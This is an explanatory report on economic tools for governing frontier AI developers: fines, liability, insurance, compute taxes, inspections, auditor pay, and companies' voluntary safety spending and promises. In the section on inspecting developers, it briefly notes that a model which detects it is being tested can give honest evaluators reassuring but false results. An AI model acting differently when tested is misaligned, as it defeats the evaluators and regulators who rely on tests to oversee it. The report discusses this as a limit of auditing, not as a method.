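If skipping a test is worth $200 million to a company and inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $2 billion to deter the company. A government can strengthen deterrence by raising the fine or improving its inspections. Deterrence also depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught and lose in court, which it will consider less likely when the duty is vague. A fine deters less if it comes after years of appeals.

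Gan's model of three competing companies implies that a month's head start is worth about 2.75 percent of a company's expected payoff, before subtracting the danger it adds. For a company that expects $1 trillion, that is $27.5 billion. If inspectors caught half of offenders, a fine would have to exceed $55 billion to deter it, and few legislatures would set one that high.

A government that does not know how much a company gains from a violation can set the fine at the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. The company then breaks the rule only if it gains more than the public loses. For a catastrophe, the fine would be more than any company could pay. The power to stop a release avoids that problem because it removes the gain itself, regardless of the company's wealth. The government must still detect the violation, which Tsoy takes for granted by assuming perfect enforcement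 in the results on standards.

### Liability

Liability lets a company choose its own precautions. The government does not need to know in advance which tests work or how dangerous a model is, because a court can judge after the fact. The economist Joshua Gans (not Gan) found that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios, and he recommends rules that respond to new information.

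The weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would reject a $40 billion precaution that removed the danger, although the precaution would save the public $60 billion on balance. A start-up worth $100 million would have an expected loss of only $1 million from the same risk.

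Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because plaintiffs cannot collect the full amount of a court judgment against it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the idea to companies that sell AI legal advice, many of them young and short of funds. It cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that a party disregards any liability beyond its assets. Customers of these companies face other obstacles too, since contracts often limit what the provider owes, the cause of an error is hard to prove, and those who used AI because they could not afford a lawyer would need one to sue.

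A small effect works in the other direction. If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would have gone to its victims anyway, so precautions cost the owners slightly less than the amount spent. With a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy, a dollar of safety spending costs the owners 99 cents on average. This discount matters for companies that are likely to go bankrupt, but hardly at all for rare catastrophes.

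*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, cites empirical studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem. Trout adds that a company that expects a government bailout has even less reason to fear a large claim.

### When compulsory insurance repairs liability

An insurer covering a disaster will charge for the risk every year, whether or not the disaster happens. If the 1 percent chance above is a yearly one, full cover would cost the company at least $100 billion a year. A precaution that halved the chance would save the company $50 billion in premiums, compared with $5 billion under liability alone.

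The insurance has to be compulsory because a company gains nothing by insuring against a loss it would never have to pay. Whether compulsory insurance works also depends on three other conditions.

First, the policy must cover more than the company could pay by itself. If the law made the $1 trillion company buy $2 trillion of cover on top of its own assets, the company would count only $30 billion of the $100 billion expected loss. No insurer could credibly promise the full $10 trillion. For smaller companies and smaller disasters, insurance can make the company count the full expected loss. A start-up worth $50 million with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm counts only $500,000 of the $10 million expected loss. With cover for the full $1 billion, it would count all $10 million.

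Second, the insurer must notice how careful the company is. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and insurance makes the company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can reduce moral hazard by monitoring customers, making them pay the first part of any loss, or refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. Trout concludes that insurance improves safety only when these measures outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages.

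Third, the insurer must be able to pay claims after a disaster and stay in business. Consider 1,000 customers who each have a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year and seldom more than $20 million. If one faulty model update would harm them all at once, the yearly average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) therefore recommends private insurance for ordinary accidents and a public or pooled fund for failures that harm every customer of a model at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reaches a similar view on legal grounds, since private insurance works best when harms are foreseeable and limited in scope and duration.

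Trout would instead aim the mandate at catastrophes. The risk of losing sales already pushes companies to protect their customers, so an insurer has more room to improve safety when the victims would be other people. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by the companies it covers), so that each developer would have a financial reason to monitor the others. Trout would also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because it would be insuring itself.

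Trout works in insurance, but the proposal fits the problem better than a broad mandate with low limits, which would mostly cover harms that companies can already pay for. The premium would be hard to set, because no one has a record of AI catastrophes that could settle how likely one is. If the insurer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the premium would fall by nine-tenths.

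### Taxes on computing power and subsidies for safety

A tax on chips makes all AI development more expensive, including safety work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines when such a tax makes disaster less likely. In the paper's model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, but every developer loses its prize if a disaster occurs.

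Three numbers decide the outcome. A 1 percent increase in computing power for safety raises safety by α percent, and a 1 percent increase in computing power for performance raises performance by β percent. Each 1 percent increase in performance then lowers safety by θ percent, because a more capable model is harder to control. (Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster.) If a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes, its safety changes by a factor of

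2^(α − θβ).

With α and β both 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the factor is 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, so growth makes the developer less safe, and a tax that makes developers shrink improves safety. With θ at 0.5, the factor is 1.19, and the same tax reduces safety because developers cut back on safety work that was keeping up with growth. For identical companies, more expensive computing power raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

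Jensen and colleagues checked this rule by solving the model for many sets of numbers but did not prove it in general. No one has measured θ for frontier models. A government that taxed chips to improve safety would be assuming that danger grows faster than the ability to control it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that the number of competitors also matters.

Cheaper computing power for one developer also has mixed effects. A subsidy so large that no rival can compete makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer can win easily while being careful. This assumes that the prize is fixed, so the winner has no reason to hurry. A modest subsidy can make things worse by keeping the race close or by pushing the other developer to take less care. Even helping the more cautious developer can backfire if it is only a little more cautious than its rival. If it is far more cautious,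 helping it is usually better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster.

These subsidies cover any kind of computing power. A subsidy tied to safety work lowers the price of only that work, and in Tsoy's model it raises safety if it goes to the right company. While downstream companies are adding to the provider's safety work, subsidizing them raises the total, but subsidizing the provider mostly replaces work the downstream companies would have done. Once the provider does so much that the downstream companies stop adding to it, only a subsidy to the provider helps. The government also has to fund the subsidy and identify real safety work.

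Taxes can miss the developers who matter most. Gan cites a 2023 finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. Jensen and colleagues summarise work by Han and colleagues that compares taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both can reduce risk, but only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

### Slower adoption

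Governments can also tax or restrict the use of AI instead of its development. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

Waiting has value because time without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In one example, the technology initially has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and if it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. The chance that it is harmful falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. The least dangerous sectors should adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt it too early.

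Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. When the new technology lets output grow by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. At 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. Damage grows as the technology becomes more powerful, and the benefits are so far in the future that delaying adoption loses relatively little. This applies when the damage from a disaster would exceed the value of what the technology produces. If the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology faster.

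A tax can correct the companies' haste. For each sector, the right tax as a share of the new technology's output is

The formula is (chance of harm × yearly rate at which it appears × chance of being locked in × damage the company does not bear) ÷ (discount rate − growth rate).

In one example, a disaster would cause yearly damage worth twice a sector's output. The company would bear damage worth 1.41 times that output, and others would bear the remaining 0.59. With growth of 2.6 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, the starting tax is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.59 ÷ 0.014, or 21 percent of output. The divisor is the discount rate minus the growth rate, so with growth of 3.8 percent it falls to 0.002 and the tax rises to about 146 percent, which amounts to a ban. Because a small change in the growth forecast changes the tax so much, the formula is a poor guide to an actual tax rate.

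A single tax for all sectors would be simpler, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt AI. If AI-written disinformation is profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy, a uniform tax will still let those companies adopt AI early. Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is to let low-risk sectors use AI freely and make high-risk sectors wait until a set date. They see a similar idea in the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for high-risk uses.

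Their case for delay assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. If using the technology reveals its problems, faster adoption becomes more attractive, as Gans found in a related model. Limits on use also don't prevent accidents that happen before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### How much growth to give up

A government that slows AI down gives up some income in exchange for a lower chance of disaster. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed the two for a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI then costs δ × v and gains g, so society should continue until

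v = g/δ.

Americans' spending on safety suggests that they value a year of life at about $250,000. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6. Jones assumed growth of 10 percent a year and tried two levels of risk, which he describes as made up. With a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. Because v is already higher than 5, society should stop at once.

With a risk of 1 percent, g/δ is 10 and society should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, v rises by 4 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2), v reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent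 chance of extinction.

In a second version, the whole risk comes at the start. With a risk aversion of 2, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent a year justifies a chance of extinction of at most 4.9 percent. Even instant, unlimited wealth justifies only 7.1 percent. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit for the 10 percent growth case would rise to 29 percent, because longer lives are worth much more to rich people. If AI is likely to cure diseases, this weakens the case for slowing it down but not the case for safety research.

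Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took up that research. If s is the share of national income that society spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggested an effectiveness of at least 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, or about $10 million. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, which is around $1,500 a year for each American. This calculation places no value on future generations.

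Jones's main case assumes that safety spending reduces risk much more effectively, and it puts the best amount to spend at 15.8 percent of national income. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of them, mainly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The calculation therefore supports a large safety budget only if there is useful safety work to fund.

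Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Judging by Jensen and colleagues' model, the tax alone might raise or lower the danger, depending on θ. Even if it raised the danger, the research it funded could make the policy worthwhile overall.

The instruments differ in what they require of a government and in the risks they miss:

| Instrument | What the government needs to know | What it leaves uncovered |
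|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | What level of safety is achievable, how to measure it, and which company can deliver it | Dangers the standard does not mention, and faster racing by companies that meet it |
| Fine | The company's gain or the public's loss, and the chance of detection | Violations that inspectors miss, and gains larger than the fine |
| Liability | Little in advance, but a court must later establish the harm and its cause | Harm beyond the company's assets, and harm that money cannot repair |
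| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to demand, and whether insurers can judge the risk | Harm above the policy limit, and disasters that bankrupt the insurer |
| Tax on computing power | Whether danger grows faster than the ability to control it | How developers divide the computing power they still buy |
| Subsidy for safety work | Which work lowers risk, and who would have done it anyway | The reward for finishing first |
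| Tax or waiting period for risky uses | The damage in each sector, and how much of it the user bears | Accidents inside the developer before release |

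## Experiments: race games, random inspections and auditor pay

The economic models assume that companies respond to their rivals' speed, the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption in randomized experiments on people and firms, but there seems to be no such experiment on frontier developers. The closest evidence comes from an online game in which people played the role of companies, and from workplaces and factories subject to ordinary safety and pollution laws.

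### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and told each to act as a company racing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Against a rival who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1; against a rival who chose Unsafe, it earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

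Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the game if their Unsafe choices led to a setback. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by the maximum risk set for their group, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 90 percent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe a third of the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one, and that a player's general taste for gambling would affect the choice. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent in a third group, added later, with a 10 percent maximum. The researchers recruited the three groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent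 of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and the pairing of players.

The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. These are a player's expected points in a game that lasts nine rounds, the average length:

| Maximum risk | Both always play Safe | Both always play Unsafe | Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does |
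|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

The middle columns show that constant racing is ruinous for both players at the higher risks, though not at 10 percent. But a player needs a lead of only half a step to win, so one Unsafe choice in nine rounds secures the whole prize if the rival always plays Safe, and it adds at most 10 percentage points of risk. Similarly, making a disaster worse for reckless companies would do little to stop a company that expects to win by taking one safety shortcut.

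The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 45 percent chance to 66 percent. Some of this effect may arise because some pairs were generally reckless and others generally careful. When Fernández Domingos and Han gave each pair its own baseline, the effect on players who had just chosen Safe fell from 1.9 times the odds to 1.3 times and narrowly missed statistical significance.

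The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result is statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Leaders who had just played Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do it again. Players also reached their positions through their own earlier choices, so the analysis cannot cleanly separate the effect of being behind from the habits of people who fall behind. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, avoided this problem by varying players' starting positions, but their game is about how much to invest in research, not safety. Fernández Domingos and Han review older contest experiments, which found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely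 to win or when the winner takes most of the prize.

If players do copy each other's last move, two who both start Safe or both start Unsafe will stay that way throughout. A common rule could then help by making careful conduct the starting point, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the game imposed no rule of any kind on players' conduct, so it did not test this. It also had no outside victims, since a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Every player had a rival, so the game cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

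Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to later experiments. A follow-up could use the design of *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), which switches punishment, reward and communication on and off separately in a game about contributions to a shared fund. But players who punish each other are a poor model of a government that fines a company.

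Some researchers have used language models as the players. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), AI agents acted as regulators, developers and users. Developers and regulators tended to behave worse when users' trust was conditional and better when it was full. This result would be a strange basis for policy, because a company has less reason to be careful when its customers trust it unconditionally. It is also weak evidence about companies, because language models have no revenue to lose and may be reproducing what people have written about trust.

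### Random workplace inspections

Field experiments provide better evidence about enforcement. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 eligible businesses that were not chosen. It matched each inspected business with one in the same industry and region, and of similar size when there was more than one candidate. The businesses were small, averaging 34 employees.

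In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced yearly injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The reduction in injuries seemed to last at least five years. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected businesses had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Inspected businesses had to meet the rules under an inspector's supervision while many of their competitors did not, so any serious competitive disadvantage from safety should have shown up here. The estimated effects on employment, payroll and sales were all slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 95 percent confidence level, the estimates rule out losses of more than about 0.5 percent for employment and 2 percent for payroll. The sales estimate is less precise. It is compatible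 with anything from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent, a wide range for an industry in which small leads may matter.

A larger test of a federal programme found a smaller effect. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The same three researchers studied 13,251 of these workplaces with funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, workplaces selected by the lottery had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years. Inspectors visited only 80 percent of the selected workplaces, and the estimated reduction at those they visited was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent roughly $4,250 per injury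 avoided. The result just missed statistical significance, since a difference at least this large would arise by chance 7 percent of the time if inspections had no effect. The study found no significant effect on the workplaces' sales, employment or survival.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. The longer period explains part of the difference. Another part may come from how the estimates treat workplaces that lost the lottery, since inspectors visited 24 percent of those within the next three years. The three researchers also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most.

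These studies probably understate what inspection can do, because they measure only the effect of a visit. As Levine pointed out, the threat of a visit may also make uninspected businesses more careful, which comparing them with inspected businesses would miss. For frontier developers, the threat could matter more than the visit, since the aim is to prevent companies from skipping tests.

### When safety pays and when it does not

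*Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) suggests that profit-seeking businesses may need inspectors even when preventing injuries saves them money, because managers overlook some safety measures that would pay for themselves. Watson compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Plants with fines below $100 per worker went on to employ about 5 percent more people, and their chance of closing fell by about half. Plants with higher fines employed about 1 percent fewer people, and their chance of closing rose by 70 percent.

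The comparison was not randomised, and badly run plants may be more likely both to receive large fines and to close. But Watson's explanation fits the difference between everyday and catastrophic AI risks. Employers can often protect workers from lead by laundering their clothes, which also avoids sickness and compensation claims. The average fine for a lead violation is $12 per worker. Methylene chloride, a chemical common in construction, seldom causes serious harm, but protecting workers from it requires expensive air filters and monitoring. The average fine for a methylene chloride violation is $6,500 per worker.

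A chatbot's bad advice resembles the lead hazard, because the chatbot's maker may gain from an inspection that reveals the problem. Safeguards against a rare catastrophe resemble the air filters, because they cost the company more than it gets back. The finding that inspections did no detectable damage to business applies much better to problems like bad advice than to safeguards against catastrophe. Requirements for those safeguards would need larger penalties, and companies would have more reason to resist them.

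### Who picks, pays and checks the auditor

Government inspectors can be scarce, so many laws rely on private auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a different system:

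- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $500) for an audit. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The repeat visits showed that 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 percent.

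Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Gujarat could already strip auditors of their licences for false reports, and it barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. These rules had achieved little while plants chose their own auditors and few people checked the results.

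The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report.

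Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect. The researchers also expected some parts to fail alone. A plant that can still choose its auditor can pick a lenient one even if the fee is flat, and random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. Gujarat adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research.

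### Inspecting a frontier developer

An AI company that chooses its evaluator, sets the terms of access and decides whether to invite the evaluator back has the same power over the evaluator that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors. A government or an independent body could fix this by choosing the evaluator, paying it from a fund that all developers contribute to, and having a second team repeat some of the tests without warning. The external auditors promised under the White House Accord will be independent in this sense only if the companies do not control those decisions.

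Repeat testing should in one respect be easier than in Gujarat. A plant's waste water changes from day to day, whereas a second team can test an identical copy of a model with the same tools and computing power. Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study and hundreds of plants, so a lenient auditor could not count on seeing the same client again. With only a few frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, the same evaluators would keep being assigned to the same developers, and a regulator would have to rely more on central payment and repeat tests. Because there are so few developers, the regulator could inspect all of them, and would use chance mainly to decide when to visit and which of a company's claims to check.

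Making auditors independent removes their reason to lie, but it does not make a poor test informative. Unlike a water sample, which measures pollution directly, a safety test measures a model's behaviour under artificial conditions. If the model detects that it is being tested, two honest evaluators can get the same reassuring result and both be wrong.

Counting catastrophes could not confirm the benefit either, because they would be too rare. The federal study covered more than 13,000 workplaces, each with around five serious injuries a year, and its main result was still not quite statistically significant. If five AI developers each had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and inspections halved it, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 61 percent without inspections and 78 percent with them. Since a decade without a catastrophe is the likelier outcome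 in both cases, it would be weak evidence about whether inspections worked.

Regulators could instead count more frequent events, such as security breaches, safeguards that fail under attack, tests that a company promised but did not run, and gaps between a company's results and an independent team's. They would have to collect or check these figures themselves, because enforcement also changes what companies report. Levine told Congress that after OSHA fined a few large manufacturers millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. The California study avoided this problem by using insurance claims. A jump in reported AI incidents after a disclosure law took effect could likewise reflect more honest reporting rather than more dangerous models.

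## What AI companies spend and do when safety is voluntary

The evidence about frontier developers themselves comes from what they spend, what they promise, and what they do when keeping a promise becomes expensive. No law required most of the conduct described here.

### The size of the market

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that capital spending on AI, largely for chips and data centres, is close to $1 trillion a year. The chipmaker Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, double that of a year earlier. About 93 percent of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Borrowing pays for part of the construction. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were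 on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

Most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI points out, but these companies still spend and raise large sums. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November (980 million at $83 each), and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

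Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which reviews the document US companies must file before selling shares to the public. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The commitments equal almost 12 years of such revenue, so Anthropic needs to grow very fast to meet them.

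These figures allow a rough estimate of what a delay costs. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in that quarter, or about 13 percent a month. At that pace, revenue would reach $24.4 billion in the next quarter, or $21.5 billion if all of the growth arrived a month late. The $2.8 billion difference is more than the company's adjusted operating profit for the whole third quarter, about $1.8 billion. This overstates the cost of an ordinary delay, because some growth comes from new customers for existing models, but a month's delay would still be expensive.

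### What safety receives

Frontier developers do not report safety spending separately. Epoch AI divided the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else.

Outsiders have tried to estimate how much effort AI companies put into safety by counting staff and publications, though neither method measures spending. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety and other research. But companies choose what to publish, and posts on a company's front page are not comparable with papers in an index.

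EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts worldwide spending on AI safety at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, against more than $100 billion for making AI more capable. It gives the ratio as between 100 to 1 and 150 to 1, but dividing $100 billion by its own safety figures gives between 80 to 1 and 143 to 1. The origin of the figures is unclear, so they are weak support for any ratio. Replacing the $100 billion with Epoch AI's $1 trillion would make the ratio ten times as large, even if safety spending stayed the same.

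The choice of denominator matters just as much for a single company. Suppose OpenAI spent $500 million a year on safety, an invented figure:

| Compared with | Amount | Safety spending as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| All its research computing in 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
| All its planned computing in 2026 | $50 billion | 1% |
| Capital spending on AI in a year | $1 trillion | 0.05% |

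The 2024 amounts are Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI used part of its research computing for the final training runs of the models it released, and the rest for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

The numerator, safety spending, is no more certain. If the models that OpenAI now monitors used $10 billion of computing power a year, the 20 percent overhead for monitoring would come to $2 billion, four times the hypothetical safety budget. Whether that counts as safety spending depends on the definition, because the monitoring also protects customers. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers raises the same question, because it makes the model both less harmful and easier to sell. Gan's model is based on the assumption that safety gets 5 percent of a developer's computing power, which could be several times too high or too low.

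### Promises that became expensive

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems smarter than people. Because the pledge did not cover computing power secured later, it amounted to less than a fifth of the company's future total. If the computing power secured by then was worth $1 billion, the pledge would come to $200 million, or $50 million a year, which is 0.1 percent of the $50 billion planned for 2026.

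OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working to combat the most dangerous kind of AI, but broke up the team in May 2024 after its two leaders resigned. Kahn (2024), in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. No outside body had the right to check whether OpenAI kept its promise, and the company faced no penalty.

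Companies also shortened their tests. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may well be true of tests that a machine can run, but running them faster doesn't reveal dangers that no one has thought to test for. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

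At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, promising to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below a set level. Several of the frameworks make a company's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a rival's risky release, but only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces it, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic would then be adding little risk, but required it to press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend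 on whether others adopted similar ones.

Each clause makes sense for the company that wrote it, but together they let the least careful developer influence everyone else's safeguards. A company that only has to stay somewhat safer than its least safe rival can weaken its own safeguards considerably.

Anthropic had made the firmest promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. The company was then worth around $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment and introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors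 were pressing ahead. According to Time, the new policy still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

By June 2026 Anthropic was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would change who was in front without giving society a chance to deliberate. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes these passages and agrees that a single company's pause would achieve little. But in Gan's model, a near-halt by one company achieves about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, though that company gives up its place at the front. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger on what the company would lose by pausing, and perhaps on who would take its place.

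By late November 2026, more than 1,000 people had signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the organisers, the Center for AI Safety, cited the dropped commitment. It also reported that the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The share-offering document partly supports the critics. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also makes clear in the document that it will not slow down alone.

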